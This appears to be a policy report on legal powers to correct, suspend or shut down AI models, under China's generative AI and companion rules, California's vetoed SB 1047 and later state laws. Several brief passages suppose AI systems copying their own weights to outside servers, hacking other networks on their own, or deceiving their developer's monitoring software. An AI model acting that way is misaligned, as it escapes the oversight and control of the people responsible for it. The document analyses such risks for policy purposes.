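| Algorithm recommendation provisions | March 2022 | Algorithms that recommend, rank or generate content | Suspending information updates | RMB 100,000 |
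| Deep synthesis provisions | January 2023 | AI-generated or AI-altered text, images, sound and video | Suspending updates, new accounts or related services | None |
| Interim Measures for generative AI services | August 2023 | Generative AI offered to the public | Suspending the service | None |
| Human-like interaction rules | July 2026 | AI companions and similar services | Stopping the service | RMB 200,000 |

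China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the 14 amending articles raise fines and extend the law's reach abroad. Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First-Ever AI Clause* (2025) describes the new AI clause as part of a shift toward sector-by-sector regulation. The clause, Article 20, commits the state to supporting AI research and strengthening "risk monitoring and assessment", but it imposes no duties on developers and gives regulators no new powers to issue orders. The law's existing powers apply to every "network operator", a term that includes any company providing a service over a network.

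The fines are small because of each text's legal rank. Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a ministry that regulates a matter no higher law covers may create only warnings, public criticism and limited fines. In 2021 the State Council, China's cabinet, capped those fines at RMB 100,000, or RMB 200,000 if the conduct endangers life, health or financial security and has caused harm. The companion rules set their maximum fines at these caps. RMB 200,000 is about $29,000, a trivial sum for a company like ByteDance. Even the Cybersecurity Law's maximum is only about $1.5 million, which for a large company is far below the EU's 3% of worldwide turnover. Such a company has much more to lose from an order to stop the service.

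### Filing before launch

The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) are China's main rules for chatbots and the models behind them. They apply to anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China, including through an API, according to the English version in AGORA, a database of AI laws. They have no compute threshold, so a small image app and the country's most capable language model come under the same rules.

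Article 17 requires a service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment before launch, and its developer must also file its algorithm with the CAC by then. The phrase originally described places where people post and spread information, but regulators apply it to public chatbots generally. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023), an analysis from the Chinese law firm Han Kun, treats the assessment and the filing as the core requirements for such products.

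Filing is formally a registration process. The 2022 algorithm provisions give the authority 30 working days to accept a complete file, or to refuse an incomplete one and explain why. For generative AI, the CAC has turned filing into something closer to approval, because officials test the model before they list the service. The developer first runs its own tests against a national standard. A 2024 technical document that preceded the standard required at least 90% of answers to be acceptable in a random sample of at least 1,000 test questions. In *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, CSET's translators doubt how far regulators can enforce the stricter parts, given how fast Chinese companies compete and replace their models.

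By the end of 2024, the CAC had listed 302 services, and its local offices had registered another 105 that ran on models already on the list. A regulator who has doubts about a model can keep it off the market without issuing an order, by asking for more tests or leaving the file pending. This resembles the licensing that some American bills propose, but the Interim Measures contain no grounds for refusing a model, and a developer that is still waiting has no decision to challenge.

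### Correction, inspection and suspension

Under Article 14, a developer that discovers illegal content after launch must promptly stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model by means such as further training, and report to the authorities. If a chatbot gives users a recipe for a banned explosive, for example, a filter would stop the answer from reaching them, but the model could still produce it. Further training changes the weights, making the model less likely to write the recipe, although it may not remove the knowledge completely. Article 93 of the EU AI Act doesn't mention retraining, so the Commission would have to request it as a mitigation measure.

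Under Article 14, a developer that finds someone using its service for illegal activities must also warn that person, limit functions or cut off access, and then keep the records and report the case.

Under Article 19, developers must cooperate when authorities inspect a service. They must explain where their training data came from, how workers labelled it and how the algorithm works, and provide "necessary technical, data, and other supports". Authorities do not need a prior alert, an insufficient answer to an earlier request or another body's approval to carry out an inspection. The article does not mention access to weights, though an inspector could argue that it counts as technical support.

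If the developer breaks the rules, Article 21 requires the regulator to apply existing laws first, including the Cybersecurity Law. If those laws don't cover the violation, the regulator can issue a warning, criticise the developer publicly or order it to correct the problem within a set period. If the developer refuses, or if the circumstances are serious, the regulator orders it to suspend the service, so the regulator can skip the correction period in a serious case. The Measures don't set a maximum length for a suspension or specify what the developer must prove to end it.

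Sanctions under the Cybersecurity Law vary greatly with the type of violation, according to CSET's translation, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). Under Article 69, a company that fails to stop prohibited information can face suspension, closure of its app or website, or loss of its business licence. In the gravest cases, the company is also fined RMB 2–10 million, and the managers responsible are fined up to RMB 1 million each. Article 61 sets fines up to the same maximum for companies that neglect the security of their networks, but lists no power of suspension or closure. The same is true of Article 62, which covers companies that leave known security flaws in their products. A chatbot that spreads prohibited political material is therefore more exposed to closure under this law than one whose developer ignored a vulnerability.

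Two other provisions let regulators intervene before they have established a violation. Under Article 58 of the Cybersecurity Law, officials at provincial level or above may summon the head of a company whose network poses "relatively significant security risks" or has suffered an incident, and the company must take the measures they require. Article 21 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's deep synthesis provisions (*互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定*, 2022) goes further for AI-generated content. If officials find a relatively large information security risk, they may require the company or its technology supplier to suspend updates, new accounts or other related services. The provisions also involve the telecommunications and public security departments in supervising these services.

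These are the closest Chinese equivalents to the EU's request for mitigation measures, but Chinese officials can act on a finding of risk without a prior evaluation. "Information security" is a narrower ground than systemic risk. It easily covers a tool that mass-produces forged videos, but less clearly covers a chatbot that gives correct advice on growing a pathogen. Officials could also call that advice unlawful content and use Article 14.

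### Appeals and foreign services

Under the Administrative Penalty Law, a company may ask for a hearing before an authority orders it to halt business, closes it down, revokes its licence or imposes a large fine. It must normally make the request within five working days of receiving notice. An order to correct a fault usually doesn't count as a penalty, so the company has no right to a hearing. The company can apply for administrative review within 60 days or sue within six months, but the order normally stays in force in the meantime.

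A developer could make a fairly strong court challenge to a suspension under the Interim Measures, because ministry rules may not create a penalty heavier than a limited fine, and a suspension is much heavier. The CAC could answer that a suspension is a safeguard, not a punishment, because it lasts only until the company has corrected the problem. The developer's argument wouldn't work against a suspension under Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law, because the legislature created that power. Most developers wouldn't want to bring a challenge, since they depend on the CAC for the filing of their next model.

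Under Article 20 of the Interim Measures, if a service based abroad doesn't meet Chinese requirements, the CAC notifies "relevant organs" to deal with it by technical and other measures, which in practice means blocking it. The order goes to bodies inside China, so the foreign developer doesn't have to do anything and its model keeps running elsewhere. Article 77 of the Cybersecurity Law also allows the police ministry to freeze the assets of foreign organisations whose activities have severely harmed China's cybersecurity. By contrast, Latham & Watkins think the companion rules probably don't extend to providers outside China, because the text doesn't mention them.

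### What the April 2023 draft would have added

The CAC published a stricter draft of the Interim Measures for comment three months before the final text. *Translation* (2023), from DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, shows what changed.

- Article 15 of the draft gave developers three months to prevent unlawful output from recurring, through retraining or similar methods. The final text requires correction but has no fixed period, so the regulator chooses the deadline if it issues an order.
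- For violations that no other law covers, the draft provided for suspension or termination of the service and a fine of RMB 10,000–100,000. The final text kept only suspension.
- The draft required a security assessment before any public launch. The final text limits this to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people.
- Developers would have had to suspend or cut off users who wrote malicious software, spam or manipulative posts. The final text refers to illegal activities in general and adds milder responses, such as a warning.

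A deadline for retraining prevents a company from postponing an expensive correction indefinitely. But three months is too long for a flaw that lets users attack hospitals, and it may be too short for one that engineers don't know how to remove. A fixed period also helps only if retraining works, and a model may start producing the same answer again when the wording changes slightly. Letting the regulator set the period allows it to treat these cases differently, but gives the developer less certainty.

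PwC's *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* (2023) interprets the dropped penalties as a preference for guiding companies to correct mistakes first. The 2026 rules on AI companions, however, restore the fine of RMB 10,000–100,000 that the ministries removed in 2023, and let regulators order a company to stop providing the service altogether.

The draft's scope is less clear. DigiChina's English translation applies it to the research and development of generative AI products as well as to public services. The Chinese sentence can also mean research and development for the purpose of serving the public, which would exclude a model that stays in the laboratory. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), another Han Kun analysis, reports that the final text resolved this by expressly excluding research and internal applications that don't serve the public. It attributes the change to public comments and notes that the exclusion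 relieved companies that wanted to use generative AI to improve their own staff's work.

### Interviews, campaigns and app stores

Enforcement often begins with a regulatory interview, or *yuetan*, rather than a formal penalty. Officials summon a company's legal representative or chief manager, describe the problem and demand changes. The Cybersecurity Law and the companion rules both provide for such interviews and require the company to make the changes. In June 2025, Shanghai's cyberspace office interviewed the company behind Zhumengdao, a role-play chat app, because its virtual characters produced vulgar content that harmed minors, and told it to correct the problem immediately. Officials can hold an interview as soon as they are ready, and it leaves little for a court to review.

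Regulators use campaigns to put the same pressure on many companies at once. In April 2025, the CAC announced a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. The first phase targeted products, such as unfiled services and tools that swap faces or undress people in photographs without their consent. The second targeted rumours, pornography, impersonation and other harmful uses. In June, the CAC reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one) and agents. It had also removed more than 960,000 items of content and acted against 3,700 accounts.

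Those figures show how widely the CAC acted more than how severely, since action against a product can range from a demand for correction to removal. Acting against 3,500 products in under two months also left little time for a technical examination of any of them. Most were presumably small tools, for which it is enough to check the filing or look for an obvious function such as undressing people in photographs. Judging whether a frontier model is dangerous takes a different kind of work, and the campaign gives little indication of whether the CAC could do it quickly.

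App stores give regulators another way to reach a service. On July 31, 2023, two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, a leading app-store operator, which press reports identified as Apple, removed nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. 解 and 赵 quote its explanation that the apps lacked the permits required to operate in China. It cited the deep synthesis provisions, which already required stores to check an app's filing and security assessment. The companion rules repeat this duty. Under Article 25, a store must refuse, label, suspend or remove an app that breaks the requirements, and a store that knowingly distributes unlawful software risks penalties under the Cybersecurity Law. The regulator can therefore block new downloads on most Chinese phones without the developer's cooperation, but this doesn't affect websites or copies already installed.

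### What ByteDance and Alibaba switched off

Five departments issued the rules on AI companion services on April 10, 2026, giving companies about three months to prepare. City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a complete Japanese translation, sets out stricter assessment requirements than the Interim Measures. A company must assess the safety of a companion service and report to the provincial cyberspace office before launch. It must do so again if new technology changes the service significantly, or if the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The provincial office reviews the reports every year, can order a new assessment by a deadline and can inspect the premises.

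Article 24 also requires the company to act without an order if it finds a major safety risk, through measures such as restricting functions or suspending the service. If the company breaks the rules, officials can require it to stop accepting new users or suspend related services while it corrects the problem. If it refuses, or if the case is serious, they can order it to end the service. The highest fine, RMB 200,000, applies when a violation has harmed someone's life or health.

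Several of the largest platforms withdrew features before any of this applied. On July 3, ByteDance told Doubao users that its agent feature, which let them turn the general chatbot into a tutor, companion or other character with a fixed name and tone, would go offline on July 15. Doubao has more than 300 million monthly users, according to The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas*. *Are we human?* (Chen, 2026) reports that the notice gave "product function adjustments" as the reason. After October 15, users would no longer be able to see or recover the related data in the app. A day after ByteDance's notice, Alibaba announced that its chatbot Qwen would disable human-like and user-created agents on July 10 and its other agent functions on July 15. Tencent had taken the same step with Yuanbao in June, according to The Decoder.

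No regulator is known to have ordered ByteDance or Alibaba to pull their AI companions. ByteDance did not leave the companion business, as The Straits Times' *ByteDance, Alibaba pull AI companions as Beijing tightens rules* reports that the Doubao notice directed users to a separate companion app. The likely reason is that a persona feature in a general chatbot would have brought age checks, a special mode for minors and safety assessments into the company's main product. A separate app limits those requirements to people who want a companion.

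The episode is ambiguous evidence about the power to withdraw a service. It shows that large Chinese companies will quickly remove popular features when a rule makes those features burdensome, even though the fines are tiny. But every company kept its models and its main chatbot, so the episode doesn't show how a company would respond if officials told it to take its best model offline, which would be a far greater loss than a persona feature.

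### Training, internal use and released weights

Most AI rules in China apply only to services offered to the public. Article 2 of the Cyberspace Administration of China's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures, 2023) excludes companies and research institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. An order under the Interim Measures therefore can't stop a training run or a company's internal use of a new model. The companion rules also refer to the public, and Latham & Watkins concludes that internal use and research would probably fall outside them.

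The Cybersecurity Law reaches further because it covers the operation and use of any network in mainland China. It defines a network as a system of computers that collects, stores, transmits, exchanges and processes information, which describes a company's training cluster reasonably well. If an AI agent that only employees can use breaks into another company's servers, Article 57 requires the authorities to order the network operator to remove the danger and prevent the harm from spreading. To comply, the developer might have to disconnect the agent or shut it down. Article 29 separately prohibits intrusions, and the police can fine a company up to RMB 1 million for one, although a prosecutor might have trouble treating an agent's unplanned attack as the company's own act.

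This power under the Cybersecurity Law depends on danger to networks. It would be a poor basis for halting development of an unreleased model that tests showed could design a new biological virus, because no network would be under attack and the company's computers would be working normally.

The government may also be able to act through research law. In spring 2026, ten departments issued measures on the ethical review of AI. Latham & Watkins date them to March 20, while *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) gives April 2, when the departments published them. Organisations whose AI activities may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review their projects. Certain high-risk activities, such as those that affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, also need a review by outside experts. The measures cover work that hasn't produced a public service, but the developer's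 own committee makes the first decision.

The Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, revised in 2021, gives authorities a more direct power. They can order the correction of research that endangers national security, public health or the public interest, or that violates scientific ethics, and can end projects that received public money or earned illegal profits. Interpreted broadly, this would allow an order to pause a dangerous training run. No such order is known, and the law has no test for when a model is too dangerous to develop. A regulator could probably stop a training run today by asking the developer to do so in an interview, since few Chinese companies would defy a direct request from the authorities. But this depends on the state's general influence over companies, and the developer would have no legal standard for predicting or contesting the request.

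Released weights are also difficult to regulate, which matters in China because Alibaba, DeepSeek and other leading developers publish many of their models for download. The Interim Measures regulate services that generate content for the public. A developer that only posts weights doesn't clearly provide such a service, while a company that builds a chatbot on them does. Regulators can suspend the chatbot, and they might treat the download page as part of a service, but they can do no more than the Commission can about copies already downloaded.

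### Content control or a base for safety orders

One interpretation of this system is that it extends censorship to a new medium. The content requirements in the Interim Measures begin with socialist core values and state stability. Whether a service must file depends on its influence on public opinion, not on what its model can do, and the law's heaviest sanctions are for companies that fail to stop forbidden information. A model that answers political questions as officials wish could pass its filing even if it were very good at finding weaknesses in a power grid, as long as the tests didn't cover that ability.

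On the other interpretation, regulators could use the same powers to control dangerous models. The CAC already tests models before launch, inspects them afterwards and orders corrections, and the Interim Measures treat retraining as a normal remedy. The companion rules have extended the grounds for action beyond a system's outputs to its effects on people, such as causing addiction or failing to respond to a suicidal user. Article 24 of those rules requires a company to restrict or suspend a service because of the risk it poses, whether or not any output was unlawful. China would need a new rule, though not a new regulator, to impose a comparable duty for models that can assist in attacks or weapons development.

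For models that the public already uses, the second interpretation is more convincing. A Chinese regulator that learned of a serious danger could take a chatbot offline sooner than the Commission could, and could find some ground for it among the broad categories of unlawful content. But it would need technical staff to determine whether the danger was real and whether the correction had worked, and experience in checking political content doesn't provide that expertise. The rules offer no comparable base for models still in development, because the ministries deliberately excluded research in 2023 and haven't reversed that choice.

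A general AI law could change this. The State Council announced in 2023 that it would work toward one, according to DigiChina's *Forum* (2023), which discusses an expert proposal for the law. The proposal, by scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had no official status. It would have required permits for AI products and services on a high-risk list, including for their development. By July 2026, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) was reporting an intention to speed up legislation. On November 3, 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, held a press conference on the new five-year plan. The next day, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would speed up work on a comprehensive law but still had no unified national statute on AI.

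Such a law would have the same legal rank as the Cybersecurity Law, so it could set large fines and create a power of suspension that doesn't depend on ministry rules. Whether it covers development will be a political choice. The government has reason to leave training runs alone unless an accident changes its priorities, because the planning agency's main task is economic growth and Chinese companies are competing with American developers that have more computing power.

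## California's SB 1047: the shutdown provisions and the veto

California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it would not have given any official the power to order a shutdown. Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced the bill on February 7, 2024. The Assembly passed the final text on August 28 and the Senate on August 29, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. The AI Kill Switch Act, now before Congress, would create a similar federal duty.

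LegiScan's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists twelve versions of the bill, and the definition of a shutdown and the rules on court orders both changed between versions. Unless another version is named, the provisions below come from the enrolled bill, the text that both houses passed.

### What a developer had to do before training

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. It also covered models fine-tuned from one of these with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. Before training began, the bill required the developer to protect the model against theft and misuse, "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", and write a safety and security protocol.

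The protocol had to describe in detail the conditions under which the developer would carry out a full shutdown, but the bill let the developer choose those conditions. One developer might have promised to shut a model down if it copied its own weights to an outside server, and another only after someone had died. The developer had to publish the protocol but could redact trade secrets and information that might endanger the public. The state Attorney General could ask for the full version. The developer also had to publish any material change to the protocol within 30 days.

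"Full shutdown" meant stopping all of the following:

- the training of a covered model
- a covered model controlled by the developer
- all "covered model derivatives" controlled by the developer, a category that includes exact copies and copies combined with other software

For a company with a public chatbot, a shutdown would have meant taking the chatbot offline, stopping any training of the model and ending its own employees' access to it. An EU withdrawal does not extend to employees' access.

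Because the shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled, a full shutdown would normally have left customers' licensed copies running on their own machines. The bill didn't define control, so it was open to dispute whether the requirement covered a copy that sits on a customer's machine but needs the developer's permission each time it starts. *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned summary favourable to the bill, confirms that the requirement didn't extend to weights that strangers had downloaded.

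The definition of derivatives also had a gap. Read literally, it covered a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning had cost more than $10 million, and most fine-tuning costs far less. The summary describes any modified version as a derivative, so the gap was probably a drafting error. A court could have closed it by treating a cheaply fine-tuned copy as still the covered model, since its training had used more than 10^26 operations.

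A developer carrying out a shutdown would have had to take into account, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. It could presumably have given a power company a few hours to switch to another system, but leaving the company's copy running indefinitely on the developer's own servers would not have been a full shutdown. The shutdown duty would not have applied where it strictly conflicted with the terms of a developer's contract with a federal agency.

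### A duty without a power to order

SB 1047 would have required developers to build in a means of shutting down their models, but the developers, not the state, would have decided when to use it. Michigan Public (2024) reported that companies would have had to enable a "kill switch" in case their systems were misused or "went rogue", which could suggest that the state would control the switch. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported more precisely that companies would have had to be able to turn off models "they directly control".

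The developer's decision was not entirely free, however, because it had to implement its protocol as written. A developer whose protocol promised a shutdown if the model's weights escaped would have broken the law by keeping the model running after an escape. A cautious company might therefore have promised as little as possible. The bill partly addressed this by letting courts compare a developer's protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models when deciding whether it had taken reasonable care.

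The bill also prohibited a developer, regardless of what its protocol said, from using a covered model or making it available to the public if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The prohibition exempted only training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law, so it applied even to employees using the model for ordinary office work.

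This prohibition would also have covered a careful developer whose model turned out to be dangerous because of a new attack, a case that is awkward for the European Commission's interim measures. Under SB 1047, continuing to offer the model would have become a violation once the risk was unreasonable, whatever care the developer had taken before. The Attorney General would still have had to convince a judge that the risk was unreasonable and the possible damage large enough.

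### What the Attorney General could ask a court for

Only the Attorney General could sue over violations of the bill's safety duties, and could ask for an injunction, damages, punitive damages and any other relief the court thought appropriate. For a violation on or after January 1, 2026, the court could also impose a civil penalty, but only if the violation caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety.

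The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for any later violation. The court would have calculated that cost from the average market price of cloud computing at the time of training. A developer that used $500 million of computing power to train a model would have faced a penalty of up to $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for the next. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the EU's ceiling of 3% of turnover would have been $600 million. SB 1047 had no daily penalty, although a company that defied an injunction would have been in contempt of court.

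Under SB 1047, a developer that trained a model without a way to shut it down would have paid no penalty if nothing went wrong. The Attorney General could still have sought an injunction requiring the developer to build one, perhaps with a halt to training until it did. A judge would have been very unlikely to order a full shutdown over a late audit report, since courts fit injunctions to the violation.

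The Attorney General would often have first learned of trouble from the developer, which would have had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it. Reportable incidents included theft of the weights and a model acting on its own without a user's request, if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The Attorney General could then have asked for a temporary restraining order, which a California judge can grant within a day or two. If the judge granted it without notice to the developer, the court would normally have had to hold a hearing within 15 days, or 22 for good cause.

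California law gives the government some help at such a hearing. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county sought to stop a violation of an ordinance that itself provided for injunctions. The state's Supreme Court held that if the government in such a case shows it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm. A company told to take its main product offline could probably show this, and the judge would then have had to weigh the harm to each side.

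An appeal could also have delayed some orders. In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that compels a party to act, but generally not one that only forbids something. An order to delete a model's weights would therefore have been suspended during the appeal, while an order not to release a new model would have stayed in force. An order to turn off a service that millions of people already use is harder to classify, and the developer would certainly have argued that it compelled action.

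### How the August amendments changed the court's powers

The July 3, 2024, version of the bill would have let a court order a developer to "modify, implement a full shutdown, or delete" the covered model and any derivatives the developer controlled, according to LegiScan's copy of the text. In August, legislators removed this list of orders and left only the words "injunctive or declaratory relief".

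| | July 3 text | Enrolled bill |
|---|---|---|
| Court orders named | Modify, fully shut down or delete the model | None, only "injunctive or declaratory relief" |
| Condition for an order | The model has caused harm or poses an imminent risk | A violation of the bill |
| Condition for the 10% or 30% penalty | A violation from 2026 | A violation from 2026 that caused harm or poses an imminent risk |
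| Use banned if the risk is unreasonable | Commercial or public | Anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance |
| Full shutdown | "Any" of three things, one of them "a covered model" | "All" of three things, limited to models the developer controls |
| Who receives incident reports | Frontier Model Division | Attorney General |
| Annual compliance document | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement |

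The legislators moved the harm requirement from the orders to the penalties. Under the July text, a court could have fined a developer for any violation from 2026, but could not have ordered it to change or stop its model until the model had hurt someone or was about to. Under the enrolled bill, the Attorney General could have asked for an order earlier, for example when a developer was about to release a model without assessing it. In that case, the Attorney General could not have collected a penalty unless the release posed an imminent risk.

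Whether a court could still have ordered a model's deletion is less certain. A developer could have argued that legislators had considered this power and removed it, which California courts sometimes accept as a sign that a law doesn't allow something. The Attorney General would have replied that the July list, introduced by "including, but not limited to", only gave examples, so removing it took no power away. The court's power to grant any appropriate relief supports that reply. In a serious case, a judge would probably have ordered a shutdown but hesitated to order deletion, because a company can restart a model but can't recover deleted weights without a copy.

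Until June, the bill barred developers from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained that someone, or the model itself, could use it to cause a critical harm. The Assembly's privacy committee removed that ban. The enrolled bill instead regulated the preparations for training. The Attorney General could therefore have sought to stop a run if the developer lacked a protocol, but would have had no clear basis for stopping a well-prepared run on the ground that the resulting model might be too capable.

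### The Frontier Model Division

Until August, the bill would also have created a specialist office, the Frontier Model Division. Legislators first placed it in the state's Department of Technology, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes. In June they moved it to the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member Board of Frontier Models.

The Division would have reviewed developers' certifications, published anonymised incident reports, issued guidance and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It could not have ordered a developer to do anything. It would also have had to advise on when an AI incident might justify a state of emergency and what the governor could then order. The July text added that this guidance would not limit the governor's authority.

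When the legislators dropped the Division, they kept the board, enlarged it to nine members and gave the job of writing regulations to the Government Operations Agency. The section-by-section summary lists the agency's tasks as updating the compute thresholds, regulating audits and issuing voluntary safety guidance, none of which concerns emergencies. Developers' reports would have gone straight to the Attorney General's office, which would have had to find its own experts to judge whether a model was dangerous. Dropping the Division made the bill cheaper and removed a new regulator that some in the industry disliked, but it would also have made it harder to file a quick, well-supported request for an injunction.

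### Computing clusters as a second off switch

Many developers train models on rented computers, so the bill also required operators of the largest computing clusters to be able to shut down customers' models. It defined a cluster as machines linked by fast data-centre networking that could be used to train AI and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to check the customer's identity and purpose, keep records for seven years and be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer was using to train or run its models.

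A second party with this ability would be useful if the developer had lost control of its own systems or refused to act. But the operator didn't have to write down when it would use the ability, and the state could not order the operator to use it. A June draft had mentioned "an emergency", but the committee deleted the phrase. An operator that ignored its duties risked a penalty of $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, up to a total of $10 million for related violations.

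The definition also excluded some clusters large enough to train a covered model. By Heim and Koessler's figures for Nvidia's A100 chip, reaching the threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take about 320,000 chips, but a year-long training run of 10^26 operations needs only about 10,000. A developer that rented a cluster of that size for a year would still have had its own shutdown duty, but the company renting out the machines would have had none.

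### The open-weight objection

The shutdown duty was most contentious among people who release model weights or build on them. Anyone who downloads the weights can change them and run them offline, so a competent user could remove any shutdown switch the developer built in. If SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down every copy, it would in effect have banned open release of covered models.

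The bill's definition of a full shutdown as of June 5 gave some ground for this worry. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), it covered all copies and derivative models on any computer held by the developer or by the operator of a computing cluster, including rented computers. It excluded models licensed without discretion or separate negotiation. That wording describes an open-source licence, which anyone accepts by downloading the model, but few readers would recognise this at once.

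The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, objected that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities "into their models" and might be liable for uses they couldn't control. It called the exception hard to interpret and "altogether insufficient". It argued that liability should rest with the person who intended the harm.

The committee agreed that the definition needed work and replaced it. It explained that a developer could install the shutdown capability in the hardware used to train or run a model, and that the new definition excluded derivatives outside the developer's control. The committee wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy" because the models they downloaded would not contain an "immutable kill switch".

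The new wording was still loose. It required stopping "any" of three things, one of which was simply "a covered model", with no mention of control. A developer could read this as covering every copy of a model, or could claim that stopping a training run was enough. By August 22, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), the bill had the final definition, which replaced "any" with "all" and was limited to controlled models. That version also includes the clause on critical infrastructure, which the July version lacks.

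These amendments largely resolved the objection to the shutdown duty but did less about liability. A developer that published its weights would not have had to shut down other people's copies, but it would still have had to judge, before release, whether those copies posed an unreasonable risk. That judgment is harder for a downloadable model because the developer can't withdraw and repair it after discovering a mistake, as it could with a hosted model.

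The committee itself doubted that developers could vouch for modified copies. At that point, the bill held the original developer responsible until someone else had spent 3 × 10^25 operations on fine-tuning, nearly a third of the minimum for a covered model. OpenAI had reported that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text). One leaked and perhaps unreliable estimate put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. An outsider could thus change a model with a tiny fraction of the computing that would transfer responsibility. The committee responded by letting the state revise the fine-tuning threshold from 2027.

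The final text gave developers more protection. It excluded harms that developers had not caused or materially enabled by creating, storing, using or releasing a model, and harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also replaced the earlier requirement of "reasonable assurance" against dangerous models with a duty of reasonable care, which courts already apply to accidents of all kinds. A company that released weights after serious testing would have had a respectable defence, but could not have been certain how a jury would judge its tests.

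People concerned about safety could make the opposite complaint, that the bill required shutdown only where it was already technically easy, on the developer's own machines. The duty excluded stolen and published copies, which might be the most dangerous. For open-weight models, the ban on risky releases is therefore more important than the shutdown duty, since release is the developer's last chance to prevent harm.

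Developers remained divided over the bill. OpenAI opposed it (Gluck, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, 2024). Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs but found some aspects "concerning or ambiguous to us" (West Hawaii Today, *Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s contentious AI safety bill*, 2024). Wiener kept pointing to the cost thresholds, which would have exempted most small startups.

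### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Governor Newsom's objections in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) were about which models the bill covered. He argued that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

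In his veto message, Newsom did not mention the shutdown duty, court orders or open-weight models, and he described the bill's requirements only as "certain safeguards and policies". He agreed with Wiener that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable". He also accepted that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress failed to act.

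Newsom's point about small models had some merit. The state could have changed the compute threshold every year from 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold. If training became cheaper, a dangerous model might have fallen outside the bill until legislators amended it. The privacy committee had acknowledged this in June. Widening the bill would have answered his objection but also placed the shutdown duty on smaller companies.

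The argument about high-risk settings fits the shutdown duty less well. It makes sense for software that ranks job applicants or approves loans, where the harm depends on how the software is used. But a general chatbot that can help someone design a pathogen is dangerous even if nearly all its customers use it to write emails, so its developer needs to be able to turn it off.

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom announced that academics including the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li would review leading models' risks and capabilities. Wiener replied, as quoted in Legal Dive, that companies building a powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". The Legislature did not override the veto, and its 2025 frontier AI bill, SB 53, left out the shutdown duty.

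## State laws enacted since 2025 in California, New York and Illinois

Three states have enacted laws on frontier models since the SB 1047 veto, and none of the laws lets an official order a developer to change, restrict or switch off a model. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, New York settled the final text of its RAISE Act in March 2026, and Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. All three require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. If a developer does not, the state attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation.

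A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller companies that train a frontier model must also report incidents and publish basic information, but the main penalty sections apply only to large developers. A company that has raised billions from investors but has little revenue could therefore fail to report an incident without risking a penalty under these laws.

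### What an official can do after a warning

In all three states, a "critical safety incident" includes a model deceiving its developer's monitoring software, outside any test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Under California's SB 53 (enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025), a developer that discovers such an incident must report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

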